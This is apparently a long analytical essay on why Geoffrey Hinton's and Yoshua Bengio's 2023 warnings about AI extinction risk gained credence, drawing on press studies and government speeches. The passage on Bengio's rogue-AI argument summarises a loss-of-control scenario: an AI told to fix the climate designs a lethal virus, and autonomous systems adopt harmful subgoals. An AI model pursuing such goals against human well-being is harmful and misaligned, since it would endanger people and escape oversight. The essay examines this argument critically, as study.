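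These reasons vary in strength. The point about copying is correct, since engineers already train large models by spreading the work over many machines, and it falls within Hinton's expertise. The comparison of knowledge is weaker, because a language model has read far more text than any person could, and its wide knowledge may owe as much to that reading as to a better way of learning. AI safety researchers had known the argument about control for years, and Hinton brought little new evidence for it. His change of mind was therefore mostly news about what AI would soon be able to do. In the worked example, such news changed the listener's belief less than half as much as a warning about the whole danger did.

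### What Hinton gave up

Hinton gave up less by resigning than people might assume. He was 75 and worked part-time, and he said he was leaving partly because of his age. Money can't have been a great worry either, since Google had bought his three-person company for $44 million a decade earlier, and he had then bought an island in Georgian Bay, Ontario. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would be reluctant to make it, and many people with no warning to give retire from good jobs at 75.

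Metz reported that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. But Hinton had already discussed human extinction on CBS while he worked at Google, so his job seems to have restrained what he said about companies more than what he said about the danger.

Hinton's regret is weaker evidence than it first appears. In May he softened it with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* reports that in October he told the CBS programme 60 Minutes he had no regrets, because the technology could do so much good. A New Yorker profile the following month mentions that he had sent a journalist a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". Anyone who believed the warning because it sounded like a confession was relying on regret that Hinton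 disowned within six months.

A better case that Hinton spoke against his own interest rests on his research. He had spent his last years at Google on brain-like hardware, and his new view implied that this approach might well produce weaker machines than digital networks. Rothman writes that Hinton came to this view "regretfully". But he had also contributed a great deal to digital networks, so the conclusion flattered another part of his legacy.

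Hinton was evidently distressed. In The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he said he had been unable to sleep for months and compared the new systems to aliens who had landed without our quite realising it because they spoke such good English. His distress is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it doesn't make his warnings more likely to be true.

### Bengio and the pause letter

Bengio kept his university post and his position at Mila when he began to warn about AI. His change of mind is easier to follow than Hinton's because he wrote about it as it happened.

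The first public sign of Bengio's concern was his signature on the pause letter in March. Other signatories included Russell, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter, as quoted by Mila, complained that nobody, not even the creators of the newest systems, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. By early May the list had more than 27,000 names, though the forum post *FLI open letter* said it was too easy to submit false ones. Hinton did not sign. He later told Rothman that China was not going to stop developing AI for six months.

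In a 5 April post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio explained why he had signed the letter. He wrote that machines could now pass for human in conversation, which was the test of intelligence that the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. He probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He thought it both dangerous and likely that people with bad intentions, or people who did not understand the consequences, would misuse these systems and their successors. Disinformation and the concentration of power especially worried him. He did not predict extinction, and he thought it would be "technically wrong" to say that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity.

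He even distanced himself from those who wrote most about existential risk, saying he disagreed with much of the writing on "long-termism", the view that we should give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future. He argued that risks are more uncertain the further away they are, and that harm to people alive today is much more tangible. He did think that systems that defy their programmers' intentions deserved study, but his March signature was mainly a request for time to regulate, not a warning about extinction.

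### Bengio on rogue AI

By May his emphasis had changed. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, set out a step-by-step argument that people could lose control of AI. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, and that might endanger the species. The argument rests on two hypotheses:

1. Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines.
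2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what its copies learned, and read much faster.

Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so if both hypotheses hold, someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own. Such a system could go rogue unless its goals reliably included the well-being of humanity. In Bengio's example, an AI instructed to fix the climate might design a virus that kills much of the population, because people are the main obstacle and its instructions didn't define harm clearly enough. He concludes that a rogue AI will be possible as soon as someone discovers how to build superintelligence.

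In the simplest scenario, a person who wants to destroy humanity builds a rogue AI on purpose. A nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of capital and expertise, but a published recipe for AI might need only hardware and code that many people could get. A rogue AI could also arise by accident, if a company or an army gave its systems more autonomy to beat a rival and those systems adopted harmful subgoals. Bengio compares such systems to corporations. We want companies to provide useful things, but we tell them to maximise profit within the law, and the most powerful ones find loopholes or lobby to change the rules.

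Bengio accepts that a possible catastrophe may never happen, but he argues that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system with human values, and that a small mismatch could do great damage if the system were much more powerful than we are. That is a fair reason for caution, but it does not give a probability. His definition of a potentially rogue AI includes any AI that *could* cause a catastrophe, so a misaligned superintelligence qualifies almost by definition, as he more or less admits. The hard questions are how likely engineers are to fail at alignment, and whether defenders with their own AI systems could stop a rogue one. His arguments about alignment draw on his own field, but he has no special authority on whether a lone attacker with an AI could defeat everybody else.

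In June, Bengio published a long FAQ on catastrophic risk, in which he said he would really like somebody to convince him there was no need to worry.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

The day after the CAIS statement, the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. On 12 August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. By his account, he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built an identity around doing something useful for society. Hinton, too, had complained that a journalist, in his case at the New York Times, made his story more dramatic than it was.

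Bengio had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on the control problem, and understood the argument intellectually. But he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he carried on with his work. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more and more impressed. GPT-4 was then visibly better at slow, deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call system 2 thinking and which Bengio had spent years trying to bring to neural networks.

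This alarmed Bengio for two reasons. GPT-4 probably worked on the same principles as earlier models, just with more computing power and longer or better training, and he had been working for over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If scale had done so much already and he could see a way to do the rest, his old estimate was badly wrong. He now thought, with 90 percent confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043.

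This sort of evidence makes an insider worth hearing. Although ChatGPT was plainly impressive, only specialists could judge how much it still lacked, and Bengio was partly judging from his own unfinished research. That also meant others could not easily check how promising his method was, and researchers tend to be optimistic about their own ideas.

The post also shows how far the two warnings depended on each other. Bengio credits a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May for explaining why human-level machines would quickly become superhuman. People exchange information in speech at about 39 bits a second, he notes, and computers are many orders of magnitude faster. Reading aloud the weights of a network with a billion connections, at 16 bits each, would take about 13 years, while a gigabit link between computers could send them in 16 seconds.

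A listener should therefore not count the two men as separate witnesses on this point. But Bengio says his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring, and he signed the pause letter a month before Hinton's resignation became public. He had also reached his view of the timing partly through his own research. The two resemble the connected insiders in the worked example, where the second warning added something to the first, but much less than an independent warning would have.

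Bengio publicly questioned the goal he had been working towards, though he kept his salary and position. He wrote that it is painful to think you may have contributed to something greatly destructive, and that people naturally look for reassuring arguments. If he is right, AI researchers are generally biased towards complacency, which makes a warning from one of them more informative. He conceded that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking.

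Bengio also had interests that his warning could serve. He had argued for years that governments should fund AI research on health and climate, and he did so again in his post about the pause letter. Public alarm about private laboratories could strengthen the case for that funding. This makes his warning a less clear example of a statement against interest, though it is no evidence that he was insincere.

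### The CAIS statement

Hinton and Bengio both signed the CAIS statement on 30 May. In its single 22-word sentence, they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with large dangers like pandemics and nuclear war.

Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, asked why the letter was so short. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, answered that a longer text can lose its main message and that "people might object to small details". The pause letter had this problem. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Hinton thought a pause unrealistic. Both could sign a sentence that asked for no policy. Meyer suspected that this was a large part of the new letter's appeal to company heads, since it made their technology sound powerful without limiting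 how they could use it. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why people with such grave fears kept releasing and improving their products.

The word "extinction" made the sentence harder to sign, but it suited the organisers' purpose. They thought that even experts found it difficult to raise the most severe risks, and a sentence about serious risks in general would not have mentioned extinction. According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, they also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, even if half the department feels the same way. A public list of names can remove that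 fear even if it comes with no new argument about AI, so it could make extinction easier to discuss without making anyone think it more likely.

The organisers clearly expected the two scientists' names to help. Hinton comes first on the list of signatories and Bengio second, ahead of the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety opened its press release with the two men's Turing Awards and described them as the two most cited computer scientists. It also boasted of three Turing Award winners. The third was Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, though a careless reader might have assumed it was LeCun. The press release also noted that no leader from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

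More than 350 people signed at first, and the center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. In a 2024 copy of the list, the first twelve names are six people at AI companies, four professors, a congressman and Bill Gates. Philosophers, climate scientists, a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes appear further down. Many of them had no expertise in AI. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time. That is a sensible attitude to warnings, but his signature adds no evidence about neural networks.

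Not everyone who signed believed in the risk. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison of priorities. He thought pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI belonged "in the same bucket", and that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him and he resolved not to sign group statements again, but his name was still on the list in 2024.

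Schneier's reading is understandable. The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in two could both sign it. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how likely experts thought extinction was. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures are easier to interpret because each had explained at length what he feared and why.

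### Their positions since 2023

Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield in October 2024 for work on neural networks. That December he told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years, up from his earlier estimate of 10 percent. Both figures are personal judgements with no calculation behind them, and the Nobel committee had not assessed his ability to make such forecasts.

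In 2023 Hinton had no solution, but by August 2025 he was suggesting one. Shein (2025), in *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*, reports his idea of giving AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became smarter than them. He did not know how engineers would do this. The idea drew on the one exception he had allowed at the Royal Society ten years earlier, the baby who controls its mother.

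Hinton's position has hardened in other ways. He rejected a six-month pause in 2023, but in October 2025 he and Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. Two months later he told CNN that he was probably more worried than before, because AI had progressed faster than he expected.

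Bengio signed the same call for a ban but has become more hopeful about a technical solution. In his May 2023 post he had written that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency. It would work like a scientist who explains the world without trying to change it. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build such a system, and in January 2026 he told Fortune that its research had made him much more optimistic. He now leads an organisation that raises money to reduce the danger he warns about, so listeners have more reason than in 2023 to check his warnings for bias.

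## How news coverage used the two scientists

In the weeks after Hinton left Google, a few journalists explained why they gave some people's opinions on AI more space than others'. On 2 May 2023 the Associated Press wrote in *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* that sounding alarms about AI had become a popular pastime, and named Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old former statesman Henry Kissinger among those doing it. But it said the concerns of insiders were "attracting particular attention", and gave Hinton as its example.

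This roughly fits the credibility explanation. Musk and Kissinger were far better known than Hinton, so fame can't be what set him apart. The agency pointed to his part in creating the technology, using the "Godfather" nickname, describing his work on neural networks and comparing the Turing Award to a Nobel Prize. But the story appeared a day after the news broke, when much of the attention must have come from other newsrooms covering the same resignation. The story also had little to do with extinction, a word the agency did not use. It mentioned existential risk only as one side of a debate over whether AI's main dangers lie in the future or the present. The agency also quoted Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until February, crediting "the chatbot moment" with making AI a national conversation.

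Hinton had also thought about his own credibility. The agency reported him as saying that he wanted to mention some good things about Google, and that they would be "much more credible if I'm not at Google anymore". That is true of praise, since an employee's compliments to an employer are worth little. But a warning ought to be more striking from someone who still works for the company, as Hinton did when he talked to CBS about human extinction in March.

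In June MIT Technology Review published a longer account by Will Douglas Heaven, *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, which the blogger Jonathan Low (2023) reprinted as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. Heaven thought the talk of doom felt different this time. He wrote that hype about AI had led to such talk before, after Hinton's ImageNet success in 2012 and the first victories of DeepMind's Go-playing program. Hawking, Musk and the cosmologist Martin Rees had raised the alarm then, but Heaven noted that "these figures weren't AI experts."

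Of the journalists quoted here, Heaven came closest in 2023 to stating the credibility explanation outright, but the people he interviewed mostly gave other reasons. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, said that people saw a sudden jump in capabilities and expected more to follow. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, thought that talking with a chatbot had made the idea of a humanlike machine more plausible. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society said the "chorus of voices" had become too loud to ignore, which has more to do with how many people were worried than with who they were. She also suspected that the threat of regulation had pushed people to take a position.

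Heaven also spoke to Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who had dismissed fears of killer robots in 2015. Ng still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but said he was keeping an open mind because rapid progress had "led scientists to rethink the risks". If he was right, that progress changed the scientists' minds first, and it may have changed journalists' minds too.

### Reporters already relied on them

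Canadian journalists had been quoting Hinton and Bengio for years before either man warned of catastrophe. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) describes a study of Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, and only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. Hinton was also among the scientists reporters used disproportionately. Hawking, the AI critic they cited most, had 71 mentions.

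Dandurand and colleagues also interviewed journalists, one of whom thought that nobody was better placed to discuss AI than the people building it. This suggests that the two men's standing mattered mainly because it gave them access to the press. Reporters had long treated Bengio as the person to call about AI, so they did not have to decide in 2023 that he was worth listening to about extinction. When he changed his mind, they would have reported his new message out of the same habit.

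Canada is a special case, since both men worked there and the government had put more than $1 billion into AI, but reporters elsewhere also relied on a small group of academics. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* examined which academics appeared in American and British coverage over thirty years. According to the summary in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the space in both countries. The same summary describes a study of 3,098 articles about AI published in four outlets over 11 years. Metz, who broke the news of Hinton's resignation, wrote more than 200 of them. A few reporters and scientists therefore strongly influenced what newspaper readers learned about the field.

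### How much the warnings increased

Ryazanov and colleagues also did their own count. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, eight of them American, five British and five Indian. The articles ran from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November in the middle. The sites published an average of 132 such articles a month before the release and 842 a month after it, a little over six times as many. (The paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.)

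A program then labelled 420,155 "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is a type of situation that certain words bring to mind, with a role for each participant. The verb "warn", for example, brings to mind the Warning frame, in which a speaker warns about a topic. The table gives some of the counts and each frame's rate per 10,000.

| Frame | Count before ChatGPT | Count after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
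|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | 7.6 | 22.8 |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | 23.7 | 44.3 |
| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | 22.5 | 31.1 |
| Catastrophe | 65 | 442 | 13.3 | 11.9 |
| Killing | 45 | 430 | 9.2 | 11.6 |

Warnings became three times as common relative to everything else in these sentences. Because there was also much more coverage, their number rose about 23-fold. The increases in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the changes in Catastrophe and Killing, which are closer to the idea of extinction, are not.

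Many of the new warnings were probably about something else. The researchers illustrate the Warning frame with a sentence about artists who warn against using AI-generated images. They had two people read 400 sentences about danger, half from each period. The readers judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. The researchers attribute this rise first to particular abuses, such as fraud, and second to vague worries about AI, which roughly doubled. Artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most things people can, came up in about 1.9 percent of articles in each period.

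These results are consistent with the press becoming more anxious about AI in general, with no clear shift towards extinction risk. But they are a weak test of Hinton's influence because only the last month of the sample came after his resignation. The sample also excludes subscription sites, including the New York Times, so Metz's story is missing. The researchers found more statements and more mentions of leaders after ChatGPT's release. They inferred that experts and people in power had become more prominent, but they did not identify the speakers.

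### How much coverage concerned existential risk

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out those that reported a negative effect. This left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. GPT-4o then sorted the effects into categories, and an article could count in more than one. Existential risks, which here include loss of control and AI acting against human interests, appeared in 7.24 percent of these articles, with 6.7 percent in North America and 9.0 percent in Europe. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6 percent, and risks to privacy and other legal rights in 32.9 percent.

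The percentages are shares of the articles about harm. Existential risk makes up less than 3 percent of all the AI articles the researchers began with. The figures are also rough. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with 1,060 that people had assigned, it scored 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. They kept only the six categories, including existential risk, in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases. Labelling errors could account for differences of a couple of percentage points between regions, but not for the much larger gap between existential and societal risks.

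*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study, examined 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. GPT-4o agreed with human coders much more closely this time, scoring 0.90. The study has no separate category for extinction, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" along with ordinary malfunctions. That category appeared in 20.0 percent of the American articles, but much of that coverage was about unreliable software.

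In the companion study, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control within this category, while left-leaning ones described systems that failed or had safeguards that were easy to break. The researchers support this contrast with examples instead of counts, but it agrees with their global study, in which existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of right-leaning outlets' articles about harm and 6.8 percent of left-leaning outlets'. Reporters of all kinds had access to the same warnings from the same prizewinners. If they gave extinction different amounts of space, their coverage probably depended on what they expected readers to care about as well as on the scientists' standing.

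### Who got quoted

The most direct test would be to count quotations by name, and *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, comes closest. The researchers examined 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024, and recorded 1,247 appearances by people commenting on the technology. Musk accounted for 33 and Altman for 32, about 5 percent between them, and most people appeared only once. Businesspeople and scientists each made up about 30 percent. The researchers give no figure for Hinton or Bengio, but the appearances were spread across so many people that neither man can have dominated the German discussion of chatbots. Either may still have been prominent in the smaller number of articles about catastrophe.

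In the German study's monthly figures, newspapers at first mostly quoted people who used the technology or felt its effects. In April 2023 this group fell to 15 percent of those quoted, behind people who build AI (35 percent) and people who offered ethical judgements (18 percent). The shift was temporary, and Lüders and colleagues suggest that the pause letter caused it. Hinton's resignation from Google cannot have caused it, because he resigned later. Bengio's signature on the letter might have contributed, but Musk signed it too.

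Coverage of the two open letters did not always rely on the laureates' names either. On 13 April 2023, the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* described the pause letter's signatories as "a number of AI researchers and Elon Musk" and didn't mention Bengio. CJR's June article on the CAIS statement named Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories but left out Hinton and Bengio, whose names headed the list. Two articles from one magazine are a tiny sample, but they match the headlines that credited the statement to executives.

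Swedish newspapers printed the argument about extinction from people who had not built the technology. For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI from Swedish newspapers. Eleven were about long-term risk, a category that covered existential threats and other hypothetical dangers. Academics wrote most of the eleven, including mathematicians, philosophers and economists but no computer scientists, and one mathematician wrote four. These figures do not show whom reporters would have called, because opinion editors choose among articles that people send them.

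### What the timing can show

None of these four research teams reports how often journalists quoted Hinton or Bengio in 2023, or measures daily coverage around 1 May or 30 May. The available evidence suggests that interest in the subject was already growing. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for English-language articles on AI and existential risk and found more than 2,000 since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. Bengio had dismissed the idea in 2016, and neither he nor Hinton was campaigning about it at the time. The search did not adjust for the growth of AI coverage in general, so it shows that articles on the subject became more common, but not that they made up a larger share of the news.

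Newspapers also discussed extinction risk early in 2023. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Swedish opinion piece of 18 February that accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. They also cite New York Times articles by the columnist Ezra Klein, on 12 March, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, on 24 March. Both appealed to the opinion of AI experts as a group, claiming that a critical mass of them thought the technology might pose an existential risk. Klein's article appeared ten days before the date on the pause letter. By mid-April, CJR was reporting that American officials were considering rules for tools such as ChatGPT and that Italy had temporarily banned it, though the concerns were discrimination, falsehoods and privacy.

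GPT-4, the pause letter and the news of Hinton's resignation all came within seven weeks that spring, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects on coverage. Comparing the six months before ChatGPT with the six months after it combines all three. A monthly count can separate the letter from the resignation, but cannot easily separate the letter from GPT-4. Reporters also need time to arrange interviews and write longer articles, so events in March would have prompted some of what they published in May.

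Even a daily count of articles could mislead, because reports of Hinton's warning would raise it whatever the reporters thought of him. Suppose a researcher found 20 articles a day about AI and extinction in late April and 60 a day in early May, with 40 of the 60 reporting what Hinton had said. Coverage would have tripled, but the number of other articles would still be 20, so the increase would not show that the subject had become more respectable. The credibility explanation would have more support if articles that mentioned neither Hinton nor Bengio also became more frequent or less mocking over the following weeks. GPT-4 could also have caused such a change, since more people were trying it every week.

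In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalled the "godfathers" of AI travelling around the world to warn of extinction, after which "we moved on". This is an impression rather than a count, but if it is even roughly right, it casts doubt on the credibility explanation. By then Hinton had won a Nobel Prize, and he and Bengio had called for a ban on superintelligence, so interest fell even as their standing grew and their message became stronger. Their standing may have helped them get attention in 2023 without being enough to keep it. Novelty would explain both the rise and the fall in interest, since a prizewinner's change of mind is surprising only at first.

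### Were journalists too credulous?

Many critics think journalists passed on the warnings too readily. Just before Hinton resigned, Dandurand and colleagues complained that reports on the pause letter repeated alarming ideas about the distant future and drew attention away from documented harms, such as racism and the exploitation of workers. They wanted journalists to stop treating AI as a prophecy and to interview a wider range of people. In the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then the institute's director, praised some reporters but thought coverage in general tended to follow industry sources and often accepted their claims about AI at face value. He also objected to sensational stories about killer robots and "wild claims about possible future existential risk".

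Others thought that reporters had failed to look into who was promoting these fears. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* found that articles rarely mentioned the movement's biggest funders, including the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. This is a fair complaint about coverage of open letters, because readers have good reason to want to know who paid for the organisation behind one. Some journalists did look into funding, including at CJR, which reported in April that Musk's foundation had provided more than 80 percent of the Future of Life Institute's operating budget. The complaint applies less to Hinton and Bengio, who had each explained their reasons in their own words.

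Some versions of the charge are wrong about the amount of coverage. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which argues that alarm leads to harmful regulation, says existential risk "gets most of the attention" while other risks are downplayed. In the global count, societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risk. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press was more concerned with present and tangible harms. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, likewise found that three leading American newspapers tended to be cautious and emphasise current effects over speculative futures. The claim may be truer of front pages or conversations in Washington, which these researchers did not count.

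There is better evidence for the charge that journalists relied too much on the people who build AI, but for years that reliance led to optimistic coverage rather than alarm. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies that found most coverage of AI was positive and focused on its economic side. The Canadian researchers objected to Bengio and Hinton as sources because the two men advocated developing and deploying AI and had a vested interest in its success. Reporters had relied on them for optimism about AI and went on to rely on them for warnings. This is consistent with journalists taking their view of AI from its most eminent builders, but the release of ChatGPT in between could explain much of the change.

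Defenders of the coverage usually say that journalists were exercising ordinary news judgement. After the CAIS statement, CJR acknowledged that company heads who issued warnings had a "credibility problem". But it argued that the experts' disagreement was enough to make AI an existential question, and that reporters might have to get used to covering it as one. It would be strange for reporters to ignore a dispute between people who had shared the field's highest prize, and they could report it without believing either side. Heaven quoted Whittaker comparing the fear of extinction to "a sort of religious fervor", and the Associated Press reported Hinton's warning alongside the view that AI's present harms deserved more attention.

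This defence works well for the decision to cover the warnings, but less well for the choice of people to assess them. Dandurand and colleagues found social scientists conspicuously absent from Canadian coverage, even though a forecast of catastrophe is partly about governments and economies. Of the roughly 730 people quoted in the German study who had some relevant expertise, 301 were quoted as builders of AI and only 150 as researchers who could explain how it worked. Editors could have asked more people outside the industry whether Hinton was likely to be right.

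## What the government record shows

Governments leave dated records of their decisions and the reasons they gave, so we can check whether a warning came before a decision and whether the decision-makers mentioned it. Their motives are harder to check, since an official may quote a prizewinner only to persuade others.

### What each kind of document could prove

Process tracing uses the same reasoning as the likelihood ratio. A document supports the credibility explanation only if it would be less likely to exist if the explanation were false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described two useful tests. A claim must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. A "smoking gun" is evidence that almost confirms a claim by itself, though the claim may still be true without it.

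Hinton's resignation cannot explain decisions that officials made before it, but the timing of later decisions is weak evidence that he influenced them. Nearly everything governments did about AI after May 2023 followed his warning, whether or not anyone involved had heard of him.

A speech that quotes the CAIS statement is better evidence, because the speechwriter must have known about the statement and expected it to impress people. But we can't tell from the speech whose signatures were impressive, since the heads of three leading AI companies signed alongside the two scientists. A meeting with Hinton or Bengio shows that officials thought he was worth their time. To show that he changed policy, we would also need evidence that a decision changed after the meeting.

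The strongest evidence that Hinton or Bengio made officials take extinction risk seriously would be a private note from 2023 in which an official admitted ignoring the risk until one of them raised it. Governments seldom release such notes quickly, and Britain usually keeps its cabinet papers closed for 20 years. Public explanations are less reliable, because officials look better if they say they listened to a great scientist rather than a company's lobbyists.

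### Leaders who repeated the warning

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, repeated the warning on 12 June, less than two weeks after the CAIS statement. While presenting a paper about lies and hatred online, he said that the alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He said these scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world had to take them seriously.

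This is close to the credibility explanation, since Guterres treated the speakers' part in creating AI as a reason to listen. But he named nobody, and "developers" describes Altman at least as well as it describes Bengio. He also overstated the warning, turning the CAIS statement's comparison of how much priority these dangers deserve into a claim that they were equally threatening. He then said that AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing, and spent the rest of his remarks on that. He had proposed one of the remedies he mentioned, a Global Digital Compact, in 2021.

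Five weeks later, Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) recalled telling the General Assembly six years before that AI would have a dramatic impact. He said that, like everyone in the room, he had been "shocked and impressed" by generative AI, and he later added that its creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. The Philippine newspaper the Daily Tribune reprinted that passage about the creators' warnings.

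Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the CAIS statement on 13 September in her annual address to the European Parliament. She attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2023), she then called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments.

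The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so the warnings did not start that law, but they may have affected its wording. When the Act became law in 2024, its preamble mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which the 2021 proposal had not. The credibility explanation predicts late additions of this sort, but the phrase comes word for word from the declaration that countries agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That declaration referred to catastrophic harm but not to extinction. If the two scientists influenced the preamble, they probably did so through the summit.

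The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave the fullest explanation of any leader. In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, he said that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He quoted the CAIS statement and credited it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. His reason for acting anyway was that "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks".

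Sunak's reasoning was sensible, since a leader need not settle a dispute among experts before preparing for a serious danger. Like Guterres, he thought a warning from the people building AI deserved attention, which is good evidence that the speakers' identity mattered. But "the biggest developers" sounds more like companies than professors, and Sunak, Guterres and von der Leyen did not name Hinton or Bengio in these passages. If both men had refused to sign, all three leaders could have said much the same about Altman, Amodei and the remaining academics. They might have found the statement less impressive without its first two names, but we cannot tell from their speeches.

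### Bengio before the Senate

The best record of officials dealing with either man is the transcript of the hearing on 25 July 2023. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, had already held a hearing on 16 May. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the witnesses in May as Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

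Ten weeks later, Blumenthal listed extinction among the dangers instead of explaining it away. According to the record published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he said that many people besides the three witnesses had raised it, "experts who know firsthand the potential for harm". The CAIS statement had come out between the two hearings, and he cited the experts' first-hand knowledge as a reason to take the risk seriously. This is the strongest evidence in the American record that warnings from insiders changed how an official talked about extinction. It is weaker evidence about Bengio in particular, because Amodei testified alongside him and Altman had also signed the statement.

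Blumenthal had also been hearing from voters. He said that when he told people AI might cure diseases or help with climate change, they focused on the science-fiction image of a machine out of control. Their existing concern gave him a reason to hold a hearing on it regardless of who testified.

Before the hearing, little suggested that Bengio was the main witness. Axios (2023) began its preview with Amodei and said the senators would also hear from "two professors". *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, 2023) announced the hearing as a follow-up to Altman's testimony. At the hearing, Blumenthal described Bengio's work on neural networks and apologised for not listing his awards, which would "probably take the rest of the afternoon". Nobody mentioned the Turing Award, but Blumenthal did use the "godfathers"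 nickname, and his office repeated it the next day in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*.

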